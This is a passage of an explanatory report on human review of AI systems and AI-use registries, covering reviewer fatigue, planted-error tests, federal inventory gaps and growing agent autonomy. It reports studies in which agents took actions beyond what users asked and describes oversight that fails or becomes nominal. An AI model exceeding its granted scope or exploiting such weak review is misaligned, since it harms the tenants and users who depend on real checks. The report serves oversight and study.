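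Short review times aren't always bad, since an experienced supervisor can recognise a simple request at a glance. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a redesigned display of an agent's work. Participants found errors faster than with the old display and about as accurately, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A manager who saw only the shorter times could have wrongly concluded that review had improved or that it had got worse.

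A more direct test is to plant some errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend this alongside tracking approvals per hour, time per decision and overrides. The association could add a few invented requests with the wrong urgency to the review queue, without sending anything to a contractor. It should tell the reviewers that it does this, but not when, and it should not use the results to punish anyone. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

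Anthropic ran a much bigger test, hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who checks 90 repair bookings a day might tire in the same way, so splitting the work into short sessions would be sensible.

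Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts, so it stood to benefit if human review looked poor. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less reason to care about the damage. But the design was simple and the result was clear. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

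In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021, journal version 2022), Ben Green argued that governments rely too much on human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found two main flaws. First, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies give agencies a false sense of security about using faulty algorithms and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

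Green instead proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives a more everyday explanation of why oversight fails, saying that the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

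Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers, though the results vary widely with the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance that allowed certain kinds of action, banned them, or required the agent to ask.

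The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with roughly 60% among people who reviewed every action. The second result is much better than the one in Anthropic's test, possibly because the actions were everyday ones, such as spending money or deleting something, and the participants had practised judging examples beforehand. But even these people, who were paying attention to a short list of 18 actions, let through about two in five of the excessive ones.

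People also tend to follow AI advice even when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low, which is where human judgement should be most useful. Participants who saw the AI's suggestion adopted it 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time, so a reviewer who spots an error may still be unable to correct it.

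Expertise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only about 20 radiology trainees, also found that more advanced trainees were much less likely to be swayed by the AI.

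*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also offers some encouraging evidence. In its randomised trial, general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model, and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements. The cardiologists usually identified these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with the model's help. The 6.5% can't include hallucinations that the cardiologists missed, so their detection rate may look better than it was. But they had the expertise to judge the model's responses, and their job was to produce their own assessments rather than just approve the model's.

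Comparing any of these reviewers with a perfect one would be unfair, because people are not very good at finding rare mistakes in other people's work, particularly when most of it is fine. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials, unrelated to AI, in which scientific peer reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

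The association can treat the share of items reviewed as an upper limit on the share of errors caught. If reviewers check 15% of bookings and spot half of the errors in them, they will catch 7.5% of all errors. Knowledge of repairs probably matters more than training in how to review. A reviewer who sets the urgency before seeing the agent's answer may be less likely to accept a wrong one, but this would take longer, so it would suit a small sample best.

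### When there aren't enough people

Two US officials took different views of the staffing problem at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors for it, Will reported. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges, minimal role", while the department continuously monitored its networks and tools. He would let agents run without a person only where an agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between them and the outside.

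Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Phogat argued that AI already threatens security, and that whoever gives it power remains responsible for the result, just as someone who hands a child a gun does.

The evidence on reviewers partly supports Rojas's position. A limit on what an agent can do works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, while a supervisor reviews less reliably when tired. If the association doesn't have enough reviewers, removing some of the agent's permissions will often help more than asking the same two people to approve more bookings.

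Minimal privileges and network monitoring are mainly security measures, though. They could stop the repairs agent from reading the rent accounts, but they wouldn't flag a booking with the wrong urgency. Someone who knows about repairs still has to check some of the bookings, and someone has to read the reports from an agent that "reports back". Phogat is right that responsibility stays with the organisation, but the organisation still has to find the hours for review.

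The association could combine the two approaches by letting the agent book only routine visits, sending a person anything that might be dangerous, and reviewing a sample of the rest. It should then base the entry on its current staff. If the deputy leaves and nobody takes over the work, the supervisor can check 90 requests a day, or 7.5% of the total, and the entry should show that until the association hires someone or gives the agent less to do.

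## Searching the registry for unreviewed systems

The table shows how many of the 36 entries in the housing association's registry have each combination of autonomy level and answer about review. The figures are invented.

| | Reviewed before effect | Reviewed afterwards | None recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information only | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 2. Drafts | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Single reversible actions | 3 | 3 | 2 |
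| 4. Linked or irreversible actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A manager should start with the three systems that act and have no recorded review. The email filter and a tool that labels photos of finished repairs are at level 3. The third system, at level 4, is an AI lettings agent that offers viewings to people who have applied for a home and closes the applications of anyone who doesn't reply. Nobody on the lettings team had mentioned it in the survey, and the keeper found it in the logs. Overall, the registry looks fairly reassuring, because 27 of the 36 entries have a reviewer and only 11 systems act at all.

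A check on reviewer capacity adds a fourth system to the list, the repairs agent. The table lists it as reviewed before effect because its reviewers look at bookings before the contractor's visit, but they have time for only 15% of the requests.

### Six searches and their false alarms

The keeper can run most of these searches with a spreadsheet's filters. The searches should cover every entry except planned and retired uses. Stopped systems stay in the search because their access may still be open.

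| Search for | What it catches | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or 4, with a reviewer of "nobody", "unknown", "pending" or blank | Systems that act without a recorded check | A harmless task where somebody would notice an error anyway |
| An owner who is blank or not on the current staff list | Systems that nobody answers for | An owner who has changed their name |
| A next check date in the past | Entries that may no longer be true | Somebody did the check but didn't enter the date |
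| "Change" access that the purpose doesn't need | Old permissions, and tools that have spread to other work | A product that offers only all-or-nothing access |
| Less reviewer time than the stated review needs | Nominal review | Items that a reviewer can sensibly check together |
| A blank where an answer is required | Questions that nobody has dealt with | A question that doesn't apply to that use yet |

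The first search raises a false alarm when it flags the photo tool, since a wrong label does little harm. The capacity search would raise one if twenty tenants in one block reported the same broken lift, since a reviewer could deal with all twenty requests at once.

Somebody has to do the permissions search by reading each system's purpose and access list side by side, because filters can't compare them. For example, the office assistant only needs to read one folder to summarize complaints. If IT set it up with a single account for all its uses, it would also have access to the rent accounts and be able to send email while doing that task. The owner has done nothing wrong if the supplier offers only all-or-nothing access, but the system can still do everything on the list.

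All six searches rely on what people entered, so they will miss a system that acts but is registered at level 1 or 2. Searching the written descriptions is a useful cross-check. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) looked at the 198 uses that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published for 2024. At least 58 descriptions mentioned automation, but the department listed only one use as able to affect rights or safety significantly without human intervention. These counts could differ even if the department hid nothing, because "automation" can describe a tool that only types up a transcript, and the question about acting alone covered only some of the uses. Still, one person could read 58 descriptions in an afternoon. The association could search its entries at levels 1 and 2 for words such as "sends", "updates", "closes" and "automatically".

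### Ranking what the searches find

Four systems are few enough to investigate at once, but a larger organisation might have forty. The keeper can rank them by how bad a plausible error would be, whether somebody could undo it, and how many items go unreviewed. The figures below are also invented.

| | Reason for the flag | Unreviewed a day | A bad but plausible error | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
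| Repairs agent | Too little time for review | 1,020 | It treats a gas leak as routine | Only before the delay hurts someone |
| Lettings agent | No reviewer | 20 | An applicant loses the chance of a home | Until somebody else gets the home |
| Email filter | No reviewer | 600 | A complaint goes unanswered | Until the deadline for a reply |
| Photo labels | No reviewer | 300 | Staff waste a minute | At any time |

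It makes sense to sort by harm first, then by reversibility, and to use volume to separate otherwise similar systems. Sorting by volume alone would put the photo labels above the lettings agent. The volume should exclude items that people review, so the repairs agent has 1,020, not 1,200. The table doesn't include the likelihood of an error because the association can't know how often an unreviewed system is wrong until somebody checks a sample.

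Some evidence suggests that reviewing the riskiest items first helps when time is short. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a hospital with too few beds, where AI models allocated the beds and an AI auditor looked for bias. The patients came in pairs that differed only in a protected attribute, such as nationality or religion, so an unequal outcome within a pair was a sign of bias. When the auditor could review only one decision per turn, it reached 65.6% of the biased outcomes by taking cases in order of arrival, and 91.7% by starting with decisions that refused treatment or whose stated reasons named a protected attribute.

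That is a large gain with no extra capacity, but the simulation was small and used one older model, GPT-4o-mini. The share of biased outcomes that the auditor caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, which could have been chance. Arslan also knew what kind of error to look for and ordered the queue accordingly. An organisation that ranks its systems by harm will usually know less about what is going wrong.

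Combining the columns into one risk score, as many organisations would, can hide important differences between systems. Suppose the association scored volume, harm and difficulty of reversal from 1 to 3 and multiplied them. The repairs agent would get 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 and the photo labels 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, which seems about right. But the lettings agent (2 × 3 × 2) and the email filter (3 × 2 × 2) would both get 12, although the lettings agent makes a few decisions that could leave somebody without a home and the email filter makes many small, mostly harmless ones. The score also leaves out why the search flagged each system. The repairs agent has two conscientious reviewers with too much to do, while the lettings agent has no reviewer, so a manager would need to discuss them quite differently.

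A Canadian case shows how a score can also hide a debatable judgement. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines a system that the immigration department uses to triage applications for temporary resident visas. The official impact assessment gave the system an overall level of 2, or "moderate", but rated its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it only triages applications and automates only positive decisions. Somebody could reasonably disagree with that rating, since applicants who don't get the quick positive decision have to wait for an officer. A reader who saw only the overall level wouldn't know about the rating or the reasons for it.

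A score is still useful for sorting a long list or reporting to a board, as long as the reason for each flag stays in the next column.

### When each owner thinks the other is checking

Some gaps don't appear in any single entry. Suppose the association's email filter passes messages about repairs to the inbox that the repairs agent reads. IT owns the filter but assumes the repairs team would notice if messages went missing, while the head of repairs assumes IT checks the filter. One evening a tenant reports a smell of gas, and the filter puts the message in "General enquiries". The agent never receives it and makes no booking, so the supervisor has nothing to review, and the repairs team would miss the report even if it had enough staff to check all 1,200 requests a day.

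The filter should rank beside the repairs agent, because the agent depends on it. It came third because its own entry makes it look like a risk only to complaints.

The keeper can look for these connections using the "Has access to" field. For each shared inbox, folder or database, the keeper lists the entries that can change it next to the entries that read it. Most of these lists will be short, whereas 36 entries allow 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible ways for one system to feed another, far too many to consider one at a time. Some matches will be false alarms, because two systems can use different parts of the same database. For the rest, the keeper should ask each owner separately who checks what passes between the systems. If each owner names the other, the keeper has found a gap in review.

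*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a similar problem in software development, where agents write code and automated tests help decide whether it goes live. An investigation of a failure finds that each part worked as designed: the release relied on passed checks, which relied on an agent's own report that it had finished. The paper argues that responsibility disappears there because nobody has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to verify it. Its evidence here is a case study, which shows how this can happen but not how often.

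The connection can also run outside the organisation. If a contractor uses its own agent to accept bookings, the association's registry covers only the association's side of the arrangement. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A single organisation has less control in each case than in the one before. The association can list the contractor's agent in the access field and ask who reviews it, but it has no logs to check the answer against.

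### Scores that decide which cases people see

The search for systems that act leaves out all 14 entries at level 1, including five with no recorded review. Suppose one of those five is a score the association uses to decide which tenants to contact about rent arrears. The score changes nothing by itself, but a tenant with a low score gets no phone call, and perhaps no early help with a debt that is about to get worse. Even if staff use their judgement about everyone they call, they may never consider that tenant.

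The US Social Security Administration has several tools that sort cases in this way, including the Quick Disability Determinations model. Two others, the Pre-Effectuation Review and Targeted Denial Review models, flag claims with a "high likelihood of error" for closer review, according to the inventory entries that Das and colleagues quote. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but the closer review can find errors only in the claims it covers.

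For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain errors, and a tool flags 100 claims, including 30 of the 50 with errors. (These figures are invented, not the agency's.) If staff catch every error in the flagged claims, they will find 30. The other 20 are among the 900 claims that nobody rechecked. The registry entry could accurately state that staff review every flagged claim, and none of the six searches would find a problem. If staff also read a random 10% of the unflagged claims, they would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of coming across at least one of the missed errors.

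Organisations tend to introduce triage when they already have too much to read, so they are unlikely to check the cases it doesn't flag. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) planned a tool called MARS to sort incident tickets from its electronic health record system by whether they might affect patient safety. Nextgov's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that tickets would increase as more hospitals adopted the system, making manual review less feasible. If MARS had missed a dangerous fault, the ticket might have waited among the routine ones. The department listed the tool as retired in 2025.

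The people who handle the cases may not be able to spot a sorting error either. According to the Canadian impact assessment, visa officers don't know the triage rules and don't receive the system's analysis. This prevents them from deferring to the system's score, but it also means somebody else has to check the triage for errors.

The keeper can find tools like these by searching the purposes and lists of actions for words such as "flags", "ranks", "scores", "prioritises" and "routes". The keeper can then ask each tool's owner what happens to the cases it doesn't pick.

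### Testing the blank-answer search on the federal file

Searching for blank answers is the easiest search to run, but its results are probably also the easiest to misread. In the 2025 US federal inventory, for example, OMB required answers about potential impacts and safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so a blank for any other use may not mean that a review is missing.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website that rebuilds OMB's file as a searchable register, counts blanks across all 445 high-impact entries, deployed or not. It finds that about 71% of entries have no answer on each safeguard, with 317 blanks for impact assessments. Das and colleagues counted 102 deployed high-impact uses with a blank on potential impacts, which was 44.9% of all deployed high-impact uses, so about 227 were deployed. The other 218 or so entries didn't require an answer,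 so as many as 218 of the 317 blanks, or 69%, would be false alarms.

The same thing probably explains much of New America's report that DHS left three important questions unanswered in 90% of its 2024 entries. The questions concerned adverse impacts, disparities between demographic groups, and appeals. OMB required answers only for uses that affected rights or safety, and DHS put only 20% of its uses in that category. At least some required answers do seem to have been missing, but far fewer than 90%.

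Even the 44.9% needs care, because 94 of the 102 blanks came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department later filled in the fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others out of deployment, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Those changes account for all 94 blanks, so the department had apparently left the question blank for every deployed high-impact use it had.

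| | Deployed high-impact entries | Potential impacts blank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 94 | 94 | 100% |
| All other agencies | About 133 | 8 | 6% |
| Total | About 227 | 102 | 44.9% |

One department didn't answer the question at all and the others nearly always did, so the overall response rate of about half describes neither group. A keeper who finds many blanks should group them by owner before following up, because 94 blanks from one department may need only one phone call.

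The blanks prove that a required answer was missing from that version of the file, not that the department had failed to consider the impacts. Air Force Times reports VA's position that every high-impact system must have an impact assessment and a plan for reducing risks before it goes into use. If staff followed that rule, the answers existed but nobody had copied them into the inventory; otherwise, the department was running medical systems without having properly assessed what could go wrong. Some of this work may still have been in progress, because OMB wanted the public lists by 28 January 2026 but gave agencies until 3 April to put the safeguards in place. The independent register sensibly shows a blank as "not stated", never as "no".

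A completed answer proves little more, since the owner may have written it without checking anything. The search also can't find problems in systems for which no answer was required. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) looked at two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department hadn't classed either as high-impact, so it didn't have to answer questions about their safeguards. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output.

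The inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared for use with these tools, and 79 of them were clinical. Most of the clinical prompts were for writing notes in patients' records, and others were for summarising patients' care. The prompts came only from people who chose to share them, so they don't show how common clinical use was, and the department had no way to measure it. The inspectors also searched a patient safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. That result wasn't reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and the department couldn't tell which records AI had helped to write.

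The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record. It did class that tool as high-impact, with corresponding testing, monitoring and human oversight. The difference suggests also looking for systems that do similar work but are classified differently. Das and colleagues found an example in the Justice Department's 2025 list, which has two entries for PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

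## Updating entries and tracking changes in autonomy

The housing association's registry lists its repairs agent at level 4. A manager can't tell from that entry whether the agent has worked that way for two years or got a new permission last week. Comparing copies of the registry from two dates would show whether its level had changed, but only if the manager can find the same use in both copies and the questions meant the same thing each time.

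Even simple edits to a registry are hard to trace when nobody keeps the old version. The US Department of Homeland Security once updated the AI list on its website, apparently renaming "Language Translator" as "Machine Translation" and dropping PageRank, a system for dealing with Covid-19 risks at airports. FedScoop's *Homeland Security reveals new AI use cases* found these changes by comparing the page with archived copies. The department did not clarify whether it had stopped using the systems it removed from the list.

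### Two growth rates for one year

Federal AI use cases totaled 3,611 in 2025, which is 105% more than in the first version of the 2024 list and about 70% more than in a later version. The first version had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, as FedScoop reported at the time, and the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes it as current on 16 December 2024. The later version had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

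Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* used the first version and reported the 105% increase. FedScoop reported an increase of nearly 70%, which matches the second version. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the later figure of 2,133 but still says the total more than doubled.

The lower rate is the better estimate because the later 2024 list is more complete. The rate could still rise if agencies add late entries for 2025, as they did for 2024. The housing association can avoid this confusion by saving a dated copy of its registry at each check and stating which copies it compares.

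### Linking 6,454 entries without identifiers

A total can't show what happened to any particular use. Das and colleagues tried to follow individual uses through the federal lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which have 6,454 entries between them. The lists lacked usable identifiers, so the researchers had to rely mainly on titles.

For 2024 and 2025, they first linked 1,126 pairs of entries with matching titles. In another 18 pairs, several entries had the same title but the bureau told them apart, and in 18 more, one long title began with the other. A program then scored the remaining possible pairs within each agency from 0 to 1:

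score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

The program picked the best set of one-to-one pairs. One researcher read the 186 pairs that passed a minimum score and accepted 170, bringing the total to 1,332.

The scores alone were not enough to decide the close cases. The researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use with a score of 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" with a score of 0.48.

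The 1,332 pairs cover 62% of the 2024 entries. Uses are hardest to match when an agency has rewritten both the title and the description, so the study probably underestimates how much agencies rewrote.

The linked entries show changes that a single list would not. Of the matched uses that were in planning or a pilot on the first list, 126 had moved into deployment by the second, and agencies had retired 157 others.

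### Uses that left the top risk category

*Reclassification* means moving an entry to another risk category, which can change the questions the entry must cover. In 2024, agencies labelled their most serious uses "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. In 2025, OMB merged these labels into "high-impact". Das and colleagues found 272 matched uses that had been in the top categories in 2024 and checked how they were classified a year later.

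| Category in 2025 | Uses | Written reason required? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

44 of the 272 uses, or 16%, left the top category, and their agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Agencies didn't have to give a reason for the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact", and they gave none for 18 of them.

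The required reasons were often uninformative too. In the 2025 list, 109 entries included a reason for being in the middle category, but there were only 69 different texts among them. All 32 of the Justice Department's entries used the same sentence, which repeated the official definition. One of them was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department had described the same way in both years. In 2024 the department had left the question about an impact assessment blank, and in 2025 the question no longer applied.

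Many of the 44 moves may have been correct. An agency could have been too cautious in 2024, or a system could have lost the function that made it risky. Another 13 matched uses moved the other way, from neither 2024 category to high-impact. Without a reason in the entry, nobody can tell whether a system became safer or the agency read the rules more leniently. Agencies continued to reclassify uses during 2026, so the problem isn't limited to the year when the labels changed.

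### Answers that appeared and disappeared

An answer can also disappear when the question still applies. To check for this, Das and colleagues looked only at matched uses for which a question was required in both 2024 and 2025. They counted a *gain* when a blank became an answer and a *loss* when an answer became a blank. Two departments accounted for most of the changes.

| Question | Uses compared | Gains | Of which Justice | Losses | Of which Veterans Affairs |
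|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have security approval? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Across four such questions, including one on how the agency obtained the system, the Justice Department accounted for 89% of the gains and Veterans Affairs for 84% of the losses. Nearly all of the 110 new answers about security approval came from one department that had left the question blank the year before, so the increase doesn't show that agencies in general had begun taking security approval more seriously.

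Some of the lost answers were detailed. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history, and said the model's features included race or ethnicity. In 2025 it left those questions blank, with no sign that the system had changed.

Agencies replaced other answers with different ones. The Department of the Interior changed its answer on security approval from yes to no for 52 matched uses. In 2024, Homeland Security's entry for Hurricane Score, which staff use in managing people's cases, described a fallback and escalation process for contesting an outcome. A year later, the department wrote in the entry that the law precluded an appeal, without explaining the change.

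Das and colleagues call the result "palimpsestic accountability", after manuscripts that people scraped clean and wrote over. They studied only what agencies wrote, so an answer that disappeared doesn't prove that a safeguard had gone. They closely read only the uses with the most questions to answer, which are a minority. The comparison of safeguards rests on very little data, because only 26 matched uses had to report on impact assessments in both years. For nine of those, the answer had disappeared by the second year.

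### Keeping a log of changes

To prevent this, Das and colleagues recommend using permanent identifiers, linking entries that an agency has renamed, merged, split or moved, and logging every changed question. Old answers and retired entries would stay visible with their dates. For each reclassification, the registry would show the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or the record had changed. The association's form already largely follows their other recommendations, on missing answers and human oversight.

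The association can do most of this with a second sheet in the same spreadsheet. When someone edits an entry, they add a line with the date, the old answer, the new answer and the kind of change. These examples are invented.

| Date | Entry | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 12, rent statement replies | Level 3 to level 4 | Criteria: a sent message now counts as irreversible |
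| 19 April | 7, complaint summaries | Access to complaints folder, "read" to "change" | System: the supplier added a filing feature |
| 2 June | 21, photo labels | Volume, 200 to 300 a day | Record: the old figure was a guess |

Only the system that summarizes complaints gained autonomy, although all three edits look like increases. The assistant that sends rent replies was doing the same thing on 3 March as on 5 March. If the keeper had just overwritten its old level, a manager comparing two copies of the registry would have wrongly concluded that the assistant had become more autonomous.

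When the criteria change, the keeper should apply the new rule to every entry on the same day, so that owners don't adopt it at different times. The keeper should also save the form's old wording, because next year people may not remember what "reviewed" meant before the question changed.

### The repairs agent over four quarters

A log of edits is no help if nobody edits the entry. In a different history for the repairs agent, the association starts cautiously, and the supervisor or deputy approves every booking before the agent makes it. The entry records this. Over the year, they let the agent book more and more kinds of repair without asking, but nobody updates the entry. The figures are invented and assume that the two reviewers each have three hours a day throughout.

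| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 400 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Share booked without approval | 0% | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Unapproved bookings a day | 0 | 120 | 495 | 960 |
| Approved bookings a day | 400 | 480 | 405 | 240 |
| Reviewers' time per approval | 54 seconds | 45 seconds | 53 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Level in the entry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Review in the entry | All, before booking | All, before booking | All, before booking | All, before booking |

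The entry's autonomy level is correct all year because the agent always made the bookings itself, but the review answer is correct only in the first quarter. Between the second and fourth quarters, unapproved bookings grow eightfold because requests double and the share booked without approval quadruples. A manager who tracked only the number of requests would miss most of this increase.

The time per approval is even more misleading. It doubles between the second and fourth quarters only because reviewers see far fewer bookings and have more time for each, but the increase looks like more careful review.

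Several plausible rules would raise the alarm too late or not at all:

| Rule | First alarm |
|---|---|
| The level changes | Never |
| The owner edits the entry | Never |
| More than half of bookings are unapproved | Q3 |
| Unapproved bookings at least double from one quarter to the next | Q3, because a rise from zero has no ratio |
| Unapproved bookings exceed the number in the entry by more than 50 a day | Q2 |

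The limit of 50 depends on how many errors the association is willing to let through before somebody looks again. If 2% of the agent's bookings are wrong, and the association wants to know before more than one wrong booking a day goes out unapproved, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. In general:

limit = tolerable unapproved errors a day ÷ error rate

The entry implies zero unapproved bookings and the log shows 120 in the second quarter, so the count is well over the limit. The association doesn't need to know the error rate precisely, because with a tolerance of one error a day, the rule triggers an alarm in the second quarter for any error rate above about 0.8% (1 ÷ 120).

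An early alarm matters here because the third and fourth quarters account for 92% of the year's unapproved bookings.

Each new count should be compared with the last figure somebody agreed to, not with the previous quarter's. If unapproved bookings rose by 40 a day each quarter, a rule based on the quarterly rise would never trigger an alarm, however high the total went. If the agreed figure were zero, the count would pass the limit in the second quarter, at 80 a day. If a manager then decides that 80 is acceptable, the entry should show 80, and the next alarm comes at 131.

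Some alarms will be false. Suppose the association has agreed to 120 unapproved bookings a day, and a week of hard frost doubles the number of requests. The count would rise to 240 even though nobody had changed the approval rules. The keeper can recognise this by checking whether the share of bookings made without approval has also changed. The increase is still worth a look, because twice as many tenants now depend on bookings that nobody approved.

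The rule counts a rushed approval the same as a careful one. A proper review takes two minutes, but reviewers had only 54 seconds for each request in the first quarter, so they were already rushing then. The association therefore needs the capacity check as well as this rule.

### Annual, quarterly and event-driven updates

An annual check, like the one OMB requires of federal agencies, takes little staff time, but it would not have found the repairs agent until it was making 960 unapproved bookings a day. To compare staff time, suppose that each check takes 15 minutes and that each of the 36 entries has two events a year that warrant a check.

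| When entries are checked | Hours a year | Longest delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 9 | 12 months | Anything that starts and stops between checks |
| Every quarter | 36 | 3 months | Shorter changes, and owners who copy last quarter's answers |
| After an event | 18 | Days, if somebody reports it | Gradual growth, and changes that nobody notices |

Event-driven updates catch sudden changes with little effort, but they depend on somebody recognising the event. Each time the reviewers let the repairs agent book another kind of repair during the year, it probably seemed a minor convenience rather than an event that called for an update.

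A mixture works better. The association could do quarterly checks of the 11 systems that act, yearly checks of the other 25 entries, and a check of any entry after an event. This takes about 35 hours (11 + 6 + 18), almost the same as checking everything quarterly, but spends most of them on the systems that act. For busy systems such as the repairs agent, a monthly count from the logs could replace part of the quarterly check.

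For event-driven updates, somebody has to know which events to report. The person who hears first is often not the owner.

| Event | Who hears first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Supplier | Test requests, and other entries that use the same model |
| New tool or feature | Supplier or owner | What the system does without a person |
| New permission | IT | Access, and the level |
| Volume up by half since the last check | Whoever reads the logs | Whether reviewers still have enough time |
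| Reviewer leaves or changes job | Reviewer's manager | Who reviews now, and for how many hours |
| Approval setting changes | Reviewer or supplier | The share of actions that a person approves |

The easiest way to catch these events is to add a question to forms that people already fill in. IT's form for granting access could include a field for the registry identifier, and the checklist for a departing employee could include a question about whether that person reviews an AI system. Without such prompts, the registry keeper would learn of these changes only by chance.

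### How quickly people give agents more freedom

The four quarters are invented, but there is evidence, mostly from programmers, that people manually approve fewer of an agent's actions as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

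Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

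It is unclear how much any one person's habits changed. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people finding the setting that changes this.

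The longest periods of uninterrupted work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so an average would have hidden the growth at the extreme. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people's habits and the product mattered as well as the model. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do more in less time.

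These figures cover only customers of Anthropic, which sells the agent. Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can test their work before releasing it. The housing association can't test a booking in the same way, and nobody watches the repairs agent work, ready to interrupt it. If the association's reviewers stop approving bookings, they may not replace approval with any other check.

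Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, or about 13 points a quarter at that rate. In a separate study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic noted that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. This second increase shows that more people use agents, not that each agent does more alone, so a registry should track the two separately.

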